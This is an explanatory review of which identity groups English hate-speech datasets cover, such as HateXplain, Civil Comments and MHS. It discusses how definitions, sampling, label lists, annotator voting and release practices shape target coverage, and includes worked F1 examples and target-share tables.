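# Which identity groups English hate-speech datasets cover, and why they differ

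## What a target label is and how a hate-speech dataset is built

Hate speech is speech that attacks or demeans people because of a group they belong to, such as a religion, a nationality or a gender. Platforms and researchers look for it with classifiers, programs that separate hateful posts from the rest. Classifiers learn to do this from a hate-speech dataset, or corpus, which is a collection of posts that people, or more recently language models, have labelled as hateful or not. Some datasets also give each hateful post a target label, which names the group the post attacks. English datasets differ greatly in the groups they record. Jewish people rank among the top targets in some and hardly appear in others, and some lists of groups have no entry for Arabs. Part of the difference comes from decisions researchers make before anyone labels a post, starting with how they define hate speech.

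### Which identities count

Hate speech differs from other abuse in its link to a group. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022), a guide to writing definitions, gives the example of a message telling somebody that they ought to be locked up. The message is threatening, but it is not hate speech, even if the recipient belongs to a minority, because nothing in it refers to the minority. Adding a slur for that minority would make it hate speech.

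Definitions of hate speech disagree about which groups qualify, and international law does not settle the question. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* explains that human rights law has no universal definition. The UN's own working definition lists religion, ethnicity, gender and a few other traits, then adds "other identity factor" to leave the list open. It covers only attacks on people and excludes abuse of a state, a public official or a religious doctrine. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, uses a mostly closed list of protected characteristics that includes caste and serious disease. It protects migrants and refugees from the most severe attacks but not from milder ones. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* also has a closed list, which includes military veterans and victims of major violent events. Researchers write definitions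 too. *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2021* (Mandl, Modha and colleagues, 2021), which describes a contest to build the best classifier, defines hate as ascribing bad qualities to people because they are members of a group. Its sample sentence is an insult to the poor.

The four part ways over age, class and politics.

| Definition | Age | Class | Political affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
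| United Nations | not on the list, but the list is open | yes, as economic or social origin | not on the list, but the list is open |
| Meta | only alongside another protected characteristic | no | no |
| YouTube | yes | no | no |
| Mandl and colleagues | not on the list, but the list is open | yes, as social status | yes, as political opinion |

Annotators (the people or models that assign the labels) for the HASOC contest count an insult to everyone who votes for a certain party as hate speech, but a moderator at Meta does not. Dataset definitions vary just as much. Khurana and colleagues tabulated 18 English datasets whose definitions or stated focus include particular groups. Two of the datasets include age, two include political views, one includes social status and one includes caste. Khurana and colleagues also ask whether an attack on a socially dominant group should count as hate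 speech, which most definitions don't address. Only one dataset in their overview explicitly includes white people among its targets.

Definitions also change, so a researcher who borrows a platform's wording is using the version from a particular year. YouTube's rules used to forbid attacks on people for their "gender identity and expression", but the company removed those words in 2025, as Tubefilter (2025) reported in *YouTube's removal of "gender identity" from hate speech rules*.

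### Target and mention

The invented post "The Buddhist centre on our street has opened its garden to visitors" contains an identity mention (a reference to an identity group) but has no target, because it attacks nobody. A post demanding that the town drive the Buddhists out would target Buddhists. A post that praises one group in order to insult another mentions both groups but targets only the one it insults.

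The wording of a question to annotators can easily blur the distinction between mentioning a group and targeting it. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset now known as Civil Comments, with 1.8 million comments from online forums. For 450,000 of them, paid raters answered questions such as which genders or which races "are referenced in the comment". The answers record only mentions, so a comment praising the Buddhist garden would get the same religion label as a comment opposing it.

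The Measuring Hate Speech corpus (MHS) from UC Berkeley falls between the two. According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), which uses the corpus to test language models as raters, it consists of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 annotators rated on ten scales, from sentiment and insult to violence and genocide. The annotators also marked whether each comment was "directed at or about" an identity group. Casula and Tonelli (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, point out that supportive comments therefore carry target labels too. In one of their examples, a woman in a hijab says that bus passengers would rather stand than sit next to her. The comment is labeled as targeting religion but is not hateful. After they converted the ratings to yes or no, they had 35,243 comments, of which 9,046 were hateful and only 48 had no target label. About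 26,000 non-hateful comments therefore have a target label, and these have to be excluded to find out which groups the hateful comments in MHS attack.

### Conceptualized, operationalized and detected targets

Even when a label does stand for an attack, the groups in a dataset's definition, labels and posts may differ. Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024) name these three sets of groups in *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, a review of hate-speech datasets. Conceptualized targets are the groups that a dataset's creators include in their definition of hate. Operationalized targets are the groups they take concrete steps to cover, for instance by searching for posts about them or giving annotators a label for them. Detected targets are the groups that appear in the finished dataset, whether or not anyone planned for them.

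They illustrate this with a made-up dataset. The researcher defines hate broadly, as attacks on race, gender or religion, but has annotators label only gender, and the posts also contain abuse of people for their politics. A user who reads the definition will expect racist and religious hate but find no label for either, while one who reads the labels will think the dataset is about gender. Neither will expect the political abuse, yet a classifier trained on these posts learns from it too. Yu and colleagues give the example of a program meant to detect hate against women that in practice reacts to opposition to left-wing politics, because the two happened to occur together in the posts. Such a program could censor political opinions.

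One real dataset began as a study of hostility to immigrants, but its posts included many arguments about politicians, so its makers added "politicians" as a label afterwards. Of the 15 widely used English datasets that Yu and colleagues examined closely, only three had labels for exactly the groups in their definitions.

Detecting targets is imprecise. Yu and colleagues used a dictionary of group terms and slurs to search posts that the original annotators had labelled hateful. This finds groups mentioned in hateful posts, which are not necessarily the targets. When they checked 33 posts by hand, three for each of their 11 categories, the dictionary had assigned the right category in 21. The method worked worst for age and body image.

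### From platform to published file

Dataset makers define hate speech, choose a platform, draw a sample, write a list of labels, recruit annotators, combine their votes and release the result. A group can be added or dropped at any of these steps. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets in 36 languages. Of these, 71 rely on earlier work for their definition, so an omission in one paper can be repeated in many later ones. Another 23 have no definition.

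Twitter, now X, is the source for 70 of the 135 datasets. Facebook supplied 15, news comment sections 13, YouTube 11, Reddit 10, and the far-right sites Gab and Stormfront four and one. A group enters a dataset at this stage if the platform's users attack it, which depends on who those users are. The group can drop out if moderators remove the attacks before researchers collect them. If a platform bans attacks on disabled people and enforces the ban well, researchers will find few such posts, but they will still find many insults to voters of various parties, which the same rules allow.

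Hateful posts are rare, so a random sample gives annotators mostly harmless material. Most researchers therefore use methods meant to find a higher proportion of hateful posts. The most common, used in 73 of the datasets, is keyword sampling, which collects posts containing words from a chosen list. Other researchers collect comments on pages that attract hostility (26 datasets) or posts by selected users (25). Yu and colleagues expect random sampling to capture a broad range of targets and keyword sampling to capture mainly the groups associated with the keywords.

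The HASOC contest of 2021 applied two such filters in sequence. Mandl and colleagues first gathered tweets during India's second wave of Covid-19, using trending hashtags about the government's handling of the epidemic, violence after an election in West Bengal, and China's role in the pandemic. They then ran a deliberately weak classifier, trained on the contest's 2019 and 2020 data, over the tweets. They took a random sample of the tweets it flagged and added a random 5% of those it did not. Chinese people entered the data through the hashtags. Groups that were not being argued about under those hashtags had little chance of being included, and attacks on groups missing from the earlier data were screened by a classifier that had been trained on no examples of them.

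The next step is to set the label list, the fixed set of groups from which annotators may choose. In 34 of the datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, annotators answered only a yes-or-no question, so the posts may attack many groups without the labels recording which ones. Another 24 allow only one label per post, so an attack on a Black woman has to go under either race or gender. Longer lists also have gaps. Borkan and colleagues gave their raters options for gender, sexual orientation, religion, race and disability, but a comment about Sikhs could only go under "other religion", and a comment about old people had no place at all. They deliberately kept the list short, without separate labels for rare groups, so that raters would be accurate and each group would have enough comments for a meaningful result.

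Annotators can only label attacks they recognise. Conspiracy theories about Jews, for instance, often use coded language and no slurs, and an annotator who does not know the code will mark the post as harmless. Khurana and colleagues therefore advise including annotators from the targeted groups, who are more likely to notice subtler attacks. Readers cannot tell whether this advice was followed for 78 of the 135 datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey, because their makers do not report who the annotators were.

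Several annotators usually read each post, and they often disagree. Dataset creators settled this by majority vote in 48 cases, keeping a label if more than half of a post's annotators chose it. They called in further annotators in 27 cases and discarded the disputed posts in nine. Voting can remove a target even when everyone agrees that the post is hateful. Suppose five annotators read an attack on Muslim women. Two choose "women", two choose "Muslims", and the fifth chooses no group. Neither label reaches a majority, so the dataset records the post as hateful but with no target. The threshold also matters. Casula and Tonelli kept a target in MHS if at least half of the annotators had chosen it, so two out of four were enough, whereas a strict majority would have required three. For its larger test set, *Rating the Raters* required at least four annotators per comment and 75% agreement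 on a single group, which left 5,990 of the 50,070 comments.

A dataset can also lose coverage of a group at the last stage, when it is released. Some researchers publish the text of the posts without identifying details. Others publish only ID numbers, so users must fetch the posts from the platform again and cannot recover any that the author or the platform has since deleted. Casula and Tonelli note that abusive posts disappear more often than others, so these datasets probably lose hateful posts faster than harmless ones, and lose them fastest for the groups that the platform protects best. A whole category of labels can go missing too. A catalogue entry for *Measuring Hate Speech* (MHS) lists eight kinds of target group, but Casula and Tonelli found only seven in the public file, which lacked political ideology. That category was most likely dropped at release, though the catalogue and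 the file may instead describe different versions of the dataset.

### What a classifier learns, and how researchers score it

To train a classifier, engineers feed it labelled posts in batches. The classifier scores how likely each post is to be hateful, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to bring the score closer to the label. After many rounds it can score new posts, and the operator picks a cut-off above which it flags them. Nothing in this procedure involves a definition of hate. Borkan and colleagues write that such systems tend to pick up the simplest associations that predict the labels. In Civil Comments, 8% of all comments are toxic (rude or disrespectful enough to drive people from a discussion), compared with 28% of those that mention gay people. A classifier can lower its error on data like these by treating the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity.

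Mistakes come in two kinds. A false alarm is a harmless post that the classifier flags, and a miss is a hateful post that it lets through. Lowering the cut-off reduces misses and adds false alarms. The usual summary of both is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

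Suppose a test set has 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful, and the classifier flags 80 posts, of which 60 are hateful. It wrongly flags 20 posts and misses 40 hateful ones. Precision is 60/80, or 75%, and recall is 60/100, or 60%. F1 is 2 × 75 × 60 / 135, or about 67 on a scale from 0 to 100.

That F1 score can hide poor performance on a single group. Suppose 90 of the 100 hateful posts attack women and 10 attack disabled people, and the 60 posts the classifier caught include 58 of the attacks on women and 2 of the attacks on disabled people. The classifier then misses eight of the ten attacks on disabled people. Catching all ten, with everything else the same, would raise F1 only from 67 to 72.

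Scores from different papers are not always comparable, either. Many researchers report macro F1, the average of the F1 for hateful posts and the F1 for harmless ones. Harmless posts are usually plentiful and easy to classify. In this example their F1 is about 97, which brings the same classifier's macro F1 to 82. The best English system in the main task of the 2021 HASOC contest also had a macro F1 of 82, but on a test set with a much larger share of hateful or offensive posts.

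## Reviews of which groups datasets set out to cover

Researchers who build hate-speech datasets most often set out to cover race, gender and religion, and seldom age, body image or social class. The most complete count comes from Yu and colleagues, who coded 492 datasets in 49 languages and then examined the contents of 15 of the English ones.

### A count of 492 datasets

In early 2022 Yu and colleagues searched Scopus, the ACM Digital Library and the ACL Anthology. Their queries combined words for hostility, such as "hate", "troll" and "dehumanize", with words for text and for datasets. The search returned 2,533 papers. Three reviewers screened the titles, then the abstracts, and read the remaining papers in full. They kept papers that introduced a new dataset from online sources and mentioned computational methods. They also added three papers that their search had missed, which they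 found in a public catalogue of hate-speech datasets. The final set had 341 papers, published up to March 2022.

Only 138 of the 492 datasets are specifically about hate speech, while 62 concern cyberbullying, 62 offensive language and 59 abusive language. People who study bullying have less reason to name a religion or a nationality, so the shares below would probably be higher for hate-speech datasets alone.

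The reviewers recorded each dataset's conceptualized and operationalized targets. They had meant to count the two separately but merged them because they found them hard to tell apart and sometimes disagreed. A dataset therefore counts as covering religion if its definition mentions religion, even if no annotator labelled a post as targeting religion.

| Target group | Datasets | Share of all 492 | Share of the 314 that name any group |
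|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 188 | 38% | 60% |
| Gender | 172 | 35% | 55% |
| Religion | 158 | 32% | 50% |
| Sexuality | 110 | 22% | 35% |
| Political affiliation | 92 | 19% | 29% |
| Others, such as celebrities and students | 103 | 21% | 33% |
| None | 178 | 36% | |

Yu and colleagues describe class, disability, age, body image and membership of an organisation as rare, but give no percentages for these categories. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) also describes hate speech toward disabled people as under-explored compared with hate speech about gender and race. Coverage has broadened over time, and since 2017 more datasets have named several groups at once.

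### Languages and sampling methods

English accounts for 298 of the 492 datasets, so the totals mostly describe English. Race is the most common target in English datasets, as in German, Portuguese and Italian ones. Gender leads in Spanish, French and mixed Hindi-English datasets. Religion leads in Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian, and is among the main targets in Bengali and Urdu. Yu and colleagues found a similar split when they compared the wording of definitions across languages. Words for gender distinguished French and Spanish definitions, and words for race and religion distinguished Arabic ones.

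The rankings outside English rest on few datasets (37 in Arabic, 29 in Spanish and 22 in French), so a single team that publishes several could change the order. The rankings also describe what researchers chose to study, which may not match what people post. *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025), which covers only one collection, sorts all 6,036 of its offensive tweets by target. Religion or sect received 14% of the target labels, well behind politics and sports (29%) and origin, ethnicity or country (26%). Gender received 0.3%.

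Yu and colleagues also counted sampling methods, but found a stated procedure for only 170 of the 492 datasets. Of these, 57 used full or partial random sampling, 52 used lists of keywords or similar terms, 14 selected by language and nine used a classifier. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, keyword sampling is by far the most common method, and random sampling is among the less common ones. The two teams probably classified the same practices differently. If researchers collect tweets by keyword and then draw a random sample of them for annotation, one reviewer could count this as random sampling and another as keyword sampling. Wang and colleagues found that 47 of their datasets combine several methods. The 57 "random" datasets are therefore not necessarily random samples of what people post on a platform, and some may lean toward particular groups as strongly as keyword collections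 do.

### The audit of 15 English datasets

To compare the groups that datasets set out to cover with the groups they contain, Yu and colleagues took 15 widely cited datasets that Risch and colleagues had converted to a common format in 2021. They chose these datasets for convenience, so the results may not hold for English datasets in general. Three researchers independently noted which groups each dataset's paper defined as targets and which groups its creators labelled or otherwise took steps to cover, then resolved disagreements by discussion.

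Definitions and labels matched in three datasets. Seven others had definitions that named groups but no labels for them, two had labels for groups that their definitions left out, and three neither named nor labeled groups. In the seven, the annotators' instructions often mentioned the groups, but annotators only had to decide whether a post was hateful. Yu and colleagues suspect that one reason is that every extra label takes annotators' time. Another is that most contests and benchmarks require only a yes or no from classifiers.

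Most of the 15 therefore have no labels showing which groups the posts attack, so Yu and colleagues used a dictionary. They started with 51 terms that earlier researchers had selected from more than 750 submitted by users to Hatebase, an online collection of hateful words. They added words from other studies to make lists for 11 categories. A program converted each post to lower case, removed punctuation and digits, and checked every word and pair of words against the lists. The figures below come from tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues (2017), posts from the far-right site Gab collected by Qian and colleagues (2019), tweets collected by Basile and colleagues (2019) to study hatred of women and immigrants, and posts from a white supremacist forum collected by de Gibert and colleagues (2018).

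| Category (% of hateful posts) | Davidson, Twitter | Qian, Gab | Basile, Twitter | De Gibert, forum | All 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 33 | 21 | 2 | 27 | 9 |
| Gender | 23 | 18 | 42 | 6 | 22 |
| Sexuality | 23 | 17 | under 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Religion | 2 | 11 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Disability | 3 | 14 | under 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Nationality | 2 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Political affiliation | 3 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
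| Age, body, class, organisations | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| No word from the dictionary | 5 | 3 | 29 | 40 | 35 |

Each column adds up to about 100% even though a post can match several categories, so the percentages are probably shares of all matches rather than of posts.

Davidson and colleagues' definition names no groups, but 79% of their hateful tweets target race, gender or sexuality, and 2% target religion. A classifier trained on these tweets would have almost no examples of religious hatred to learn from, despite the broad definition. The Gab posts are spread more evenly across groups, and the share targeting religion is five times as large. Basile and colleagues' tweets match their dataset's stated focus, at least for women.

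Even when a dataset's creators named the groups it covers, a single category they had not named could account for between 1% and 16% of the hateful posts. Other groups appear in a dataset's definition of hate speech but rarely in its data. For example, Founta and colleagues (2018) include attacks on religion and disability in their definition, but the dictionary matched only about 1% of their hateful tweets to each.

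Yu and colleagues noticed that the named groups took up a larger share of the posts in datasets where researchers had also labelled them. They suggest that writing labels keeps researchers and annotators thinking about the groups throughout the work. That is plausible, but 15 datasets are too few to establish it, and some cases have a simpler explanation. Jha and Mamidi (2017) set out to study only sexism and collected their tweets accordingly, so gender would probably have had its 60% share of their data without any labels.

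### How reliable the dictionary is

Yu and colleagues checked 33 posts by hand and give the dictionary's precision as 68%, although 21 correct out of 33 is 64%. With so few posts, the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 78%. The check also gave every category equal weight, including age and body image, where the dictionary did worst. Matches in gender and race are far more common and were more often correct, so precision across all matches is probably higher than in the check.

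Nobody knows the dictionary's recall, the share of attacks on a group that it catches. Of all the hateful posts, 35% contain no word from its lists, as do 76% of those from Founta and colleagues. Some of these posts attack no group. One of the 15 datasets, by Zampieri and colleagues (2019), has labels for offensive tweets but not for hate speech, so the third of its tweets that the audit treats as hateful must include ordinary insults. Other posts attack a group in words that the lists lack. The disability list, for example, consists entirely of slurs, so a post that calls disabled people a burden on taxpayers would match nothing. "Muslim", "Jewish" and "Christian" are on the lists, but "Arab", "Hindu" and "refugee" are not, and "immigrant" appears only after the word "illegal". The lack of "immigrant" on its own may explain part of the 29% that went unmatched in Basile and colleagues' tweets,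 since they were looking for hatred of immigrants in particular.

The dictionary also overcounts disability, which makes up 9% of the total across the 15 datasets, more than twice the share of religion, although few dataset makers plan to cover it. The likely reason is that people use slurs for intellectual disability against anyone they think is stupid. Such posts demean disabled people, but the writers are usually attacking someone else. The disability list even includes an insult for liberals.

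The categories are too broad to show whether Jewish people, Muslims or Arabs are well covered. The religion list combines terms for Jews, Muslims and Christians, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate Islamophobia from hostility to Christians. Terms for Jewish people are spread over the religion, race and nationality lists, and a few appear in all three, so an antisemitic post on Gab may add to the 21% for race, the 11% for religion, or both. The number of posts that attack Jewish people therefore cannot be calculated from these figures, only from datasets with a separate label for them.

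### The groups that definitions name

The overview by Khurana and colleagues covers only definitions and names groups more precisely. Of its 18 datasets that specify groups, 17 include race, ethnicity or another form of origin, 16 include gender, 14 religion, 12 sexual orientation, and 11 disability or health. Only one includes overweight people.

Disability is thus in most of these definitions, yet Yu and colleagues rank it among the rarer targets. Part of the gap comes from the samples, since Khurana and colleagues looked only at datasets that address hate speech. Another part may arise because researchers often copy a platform's list of protected characteristics, which usually includes disability. Adding disability to a definition is also much easier than finding enough posts that attack disabled people.

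Most definitions name only characteristics, such as "religion", without specifying groups. A few name specific groups. Röttger and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of test sentences for classifiers, list women, trans people, Black people, immigrants, Muslims, gay people and disabled people. Chung and colleagues (2019) cover only Islamophobia. In the overview, only the entry for Fanton and colleagues (2021) mentions Jews, and it also includes Romani people. No entry mentions Arabs. The datasets may still cover groups missing from the overview, because Khurana and colleagues replaced many specific terms with general ones. For example, HateXplain, a collection of Twitter and Gab posts, is the one dataset that explicitly includes white people, but the overview lists it simply under "race".

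Researchers who did not create a dataset may also have to guess at its definition. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a test of automated moderation that required a definition for each dataset, reports that HateXplain's instructions to annotators were never published. It instead uses a paraphrase of Davidson and colleagues' definition, which refers only to "a targeted social group". This would suggest to readers that HateXplain leaves its targets open, whereas Khurana and colleagues' overview lists gender, origin, religion and sexual orientation for the dataset.

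Even a dataset's published definition of hate speech is a poor guide to what a classifier will learn from the data. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (*DefVerify*, 2024) trained classifiers on six well-known English datasets and found gaps between the datasets' definitions and what the classifiers labelled hateful.

### Reviews since 2022

Yu and colleagues' count ends in March 2022, and the main reviews published since then count other things. Wang and colleagues' survey covers 135 datasets, up to early 2025. In 67 of them (50%), the definition states a basis for hate, such as identity or group membership. That is lower than the 64% of datasets in which Yu and colleagues found a named group, but Yu and colleagues also accepted groups that appeared only in labels or sampling. Wang and colleagues did not tally which groups the definitions name.

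*A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues, 2025), which covers hate speech, describes 28 datasets with English text, published between 2016 and 2023. Only 11 set out to cover hate speech as a whole. Nine address one or two kinds, such as misogyny, racism or Islamophobia, and others address broader concepts such as toxicity. Eight of the 28 have labels for between six and 34 identity groups or characteristics.

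Four of the 28 datasets are devoted to sexism or misogyny, one to Islamophobia, and none to antisemitism or hatred of disabled people. The search may have contributed to this, because its terms included "racism" and "sexism" but no word for hatred of Jews, Muslims or disabled people. Wang and colleagues left "racism" and "sexism" out of their own search to avoid favouring particular kinds of hate.

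The dataset by Vidgen and colleagues (2021) has 34 target labels, but its definition of hate speech gives only ethnic origin, religion, gender and sexual orientation as examples. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) prints this definition next to a nearly identical one that Warner and Hirschberg wrote in 2012, which gives the same four examples. Counting only the characteristics named in definitions would therefore greatly understate the dataset's coverage.

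Reviews from 2026 have not closed the gap either. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) sorts datasets by language, not by target. *PersonaHate* (2026), which introduces a method for generating training posts, compares a handful of English datasets and finds that the older ones still cover groups unevenly. It also describes a newer kind of dataset, which Yu and colleagues searched too early to include. One example, HateBenchSet, consists of 7,838 posts written by language models and covers 34 groups in six categories, all chosen in advance. Researchers who build datasets this way decide the mix of targets directly.

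## Counts of labelled targets in the main English datasets

Few English datasets label individual target groups, so few can show how much of their hate is aimed at, for example, Jewish people or Arabs. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) searched two surveys and an online catalogue for datasets whose annotators could name any group as the target. They left out datasets limited to particular groups, such as women and immigrants, datasets that record only a broad category such as race, and synthetic data. Seven English datasets remained, and four were large enough to compare many groups: Civil Comments, MHS, HateXplain and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), a collection of posts from Reddit, Twitter and far-right sites. The other three are a Reddit collection of 27,494 entries, 19,650 tweets gathered by ElSherief and colleagues (2021), and 3,222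 comments from YouTube and Facebook.

### Widely used datasets with no target labels

Some of the best-known datasets have no target labels to count. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) compares its dataset with four others, three of which lack target labels: the 24,802 tweets of Davidson and colleagues, the 80,000 of Founta and colleagues, and the 16,914 of Waseem and Hovy (2016). Waseem and Hovy's annotators sorted tweets into racist, sexist and normal, but the racist label does not separate hatred of Black people from hatred of Jews or Arabs.

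*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) provides target labels for part of three existing Twitter datasets. Its corpus, SBIC, includes 11,864 tweets from Founta and colleagues, 3,008 from Davidson and colleagues and 1,816 from Waseem and Hovy, which is between 11% and 15% of each original dataset. New annotators labelled which groups the offensive tweets concerned. The selection is not random, because Sap and colleagues dropped replies, retweets and tweets with links.

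The fourth dataset in the comparison, by Ousidhoum and colleagues (2019), has target labels and contains 13,000 posts in English, French and Arabic. The comparison gives one total for all three languages and no figures by group, so the table below leaves out the English posts.

### The counts side by side

In the table, "no label" means annotators had no way to record the group. "No count" means they could record it, but the papers cited here give no figure. "Lower" means the group has a label but ranks below the leading targets. The second column gives the denominator for each share.

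| Dataset, platform and size | Counted among | Jewish | Muslim | Arab or Middle Eastern | Black | Women | LGBTQ+ | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain: Twitter and Gab, 20,148 posts | 5,935 hateful posts | top three | top three | lower | top three | lower | fourth (gay) | lower |
| HateXplain | 5,480 offensive posts | lower | lower | lower | top three | top three | top three (gay) | lower |
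| MHS: YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, 50,070 comments | 9,261 hateful comments | no count | no count | no count | 21% | 30% | 3% (trans) | no count |
| MHS | 32,779 comments, hateful or not | no count | no count | no count | 14% | 27% | 4% (trans) | no count |
| SBIC: Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront, 44,671 posts | offensive posts | no count | no count | no count | no count | no count | no count | no count |
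| Civil Comments: news sites, 1.8 million comments | 191,671 comments that mention a group | 4% | 11% | no label | 9% | 29% | 6% (gay) | no label |
| Gab Hate Corpus: Gab, 27,665 posts | 7,801 hateful posts with a target | no label | no label | no label | no label | no label | 5% (sexual orientation) | no label |
| HateCheck: 3,901 artificial test sentences | all 3,901 sentences, with or without a target | no label | 13% | no label | 13% | 26% (with trans people) | 15% (gay) | 13% |

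The MHS percentages are sums of the training and test figures for six groups in *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (Islam, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Those two portions make up 85% of the comments kept in that study. The Civil Comments percentages use the counts in *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection* (Kumar and Kumar, 2021).

The figures in the last two rows are less direct. *Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) tests a program for predicting targets on two datasets, the Gab Hate Corpus and HateCheck, a set of test sentences by Röttger and colleagues. The paper reports a chance accuracy for each category, which appears to be the accuracy of always answering "no". If so, subtracting it from 100% gives the category's share. The HateCheck results support this reading, since its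 seven groups come out at roughly equal sizes, as expected of a set designed to test each of them.

### Hateful and offensive posts in HateXplain

Three annotators read each HateXplain post and judged it hateful, offensive or normal. They also picked the groups it concerned from a list of 16, including Arabs, Jews, Muslims, and refugees or immigrants. A judgement or group counts if at least two annotators chose it. By this rule, 5,935 posts are hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal. On the remaining 919 posts, each annotator gave a different judgement.

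Among hateful posts, the three most common targets are Black people (labelled "African"), Muslims and Jews. Gay people come fourth, according to *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (2023), which used the dataset to train a classifier. Among offensive posts, the three most common targets are women, Black people and gay people.

Part of the difference probably comes from where Mathew and colleagues drew the line between offensive and hateful posts. They followed Davidson and colleagues in separating offensive language from hate, and argued that some crude words for women are common in rap lyrics and everyday posts. An annotator who accepts this will mark many insults to women as only offensive. The words that annotators highlighted as reasons for their judgements fit this explanation. In hateful posts, the three most common are a slur for Black people, a slur for Jews and an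 old word for Muslims, which appear in 30% of those posts. In offensive posts, they are a slur for intellectual disability, an insult for women and the word "white", which appear in 47%.

The far-right site Gab supplied 88% of the hateful posts but only 58% of the offensive ones, so the ranking of targets among hateful posts mostly reflects Gab. Annotators judged only 708 of the dataset's 9,055 tweets hateful.

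Two classifiers trained on HateXplain can therefore learn from different mixes of targets, depending on whether their developers count offensive posts as positive examples. If only hateful posts count, attacks on Jews and Muslims are plentiful and attacks on women are comparatively scarce. If hateful and offensive posts are merged, women become one of the main targets. Mathew and colleagues merge them, under the name "toxic", when they test classifiers for bias.

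HateXplain's labels are also concentrated on a few groups. *PersonaHate* gives the three most frequent groups 44.4% of labelled instances and the ten least frequent 2.7%. These percentages must include categories beyond the 16 published groups, such as "None", "Others" or some that Mathew and colleagues later removed. Otherwise, the remaining three groups would hold 52.9%, or 17.6% each on average, which is more than the 14.8% average of the three most frequent. The percentages may also include normal posts, because annotators recorded groups for those too. The 44.4% therefore measures how uneven the labels are and should not be taken as the share of hate aimed at Black people, Muslims and Jews.

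Mathew and colleagues analysed only the ten groups with at least 100 posts, including Arabs and refugees. Buddhists, Christians, Hindus, men, heterosexual people and Indigenous people have labels but fewer than 100 posts each. Mathew and colleagues removed the labels for sexual and gender identities other than gay and heterosexual because they were rare, so the published list does not show that anyone looked for these groups. The list also has no label for disabled people, even though a slur for intellectual disability is among the words annotators highlighted most in offensive posts.

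### Mentions and toxic comments in Civil Comments

The Civil Comments figures include both friendly and hostile mentions of a group. Kumar and Kumar list the number of comments for each of nine groups and the percentage that are toxic. Multiplying the two gives an approximate number of toxic comments, which is more comparable to the counts for the other datasets.

| Group | Comments that mention it | Share that are toxic | Toxic comments (approximate) |
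|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 64,544 | 9.6% | 6,200 |
| Women | 55,048 | 9.1% | 5,000 |
| Christians | 40,697 | 5.6% | 2,300 |
| White people | 28,831 | 17.8% | 5,100 |
| Muslims | 21,323 | 14.9% | 3,200 |
| Black people | 17,161 | 19.7% | 3,400 |
| Gay and lesbian people | 11,060 | 19.0% | 2,100 |
| Jewish people | 7,669 | 10.3% | 790 |
| People with a mental illness | 6,218 | 14.1% | 880 |

Ranking the groups by number of toxic comments instead of mentions moves Christians from third to sixth and Black people from sixth to fourth, and puts White people ahead of women. By the share of comments mentioning them that are toxic, Black people rank first and gay people second, while men and women fall to seventh and eighth. Jewish people are near the bottom by mentions and last by number of toxic comments, but sixth by toxic share.

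A toxic comment that mentions a group may be aimed at somebody else. For example, the high figure for white people probably includes some insults to white supremacists. Yoder and colleagues found that "supremacist" and "fascist" were among the words most typical of hate recorded as targeting white people, in a pool of data that included Civil Comments. Civil Comments also has a label for identity attacks, which is closer to hate speech, but Kumar and Kumar's counts by group use the broader toxicity label.

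Published counts for Civil Comments differ. Borkan and colleagues count more comments mentioning women (53,429) than men (44,484), whereas Kumar and Kumar count over 9,000 more mentioning men than women. Borkan and colleagues classify 28% of comments mentioning gay people as toxic, while Kumar and Kumar classify 19% as toxic. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias in Toxic Comment* (2019) reports the same figures as Kumar and Kumar. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), which uses the full release of 1,999,516 comments, reports toxic shares almost identical to those of Borkan and colleagues. The most likely cause is that the papers use different cut-offs for the raters' votes needed to count a comment as toxic or as mentioning a group.

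This dispute does not affect where Jewish people rank. *MAFIA* (2024), a paper on making language models more inclusive, counts 835 comments that mention them in the test portion, the fewest of eight groups. Muslims are mentioned in 2,040 comments and women in 5,155.

Raters also missed some mentions. Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani (2022), in *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, searched 18,948 comments that raters had not linked to gender or sexual orientation, using a structured vocabulary of more than 14,000 entries on those subjects. They report relevant terms in 575 of the comments, or 3%. In one comment on gender dysphoria, the distress that many transgender people experience, all of the raters missed the link to transgender people, and the comment was labelled as being about mental illness. Other finds are weaker, such as a comment about abortion that mentions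 choosing a baby's sex. The sample gave equal weight to comments about religion, race, disability and no group, so the 3% can't be used to correct the counts for the whole dataset.

### All comments and hateful comments in MHS

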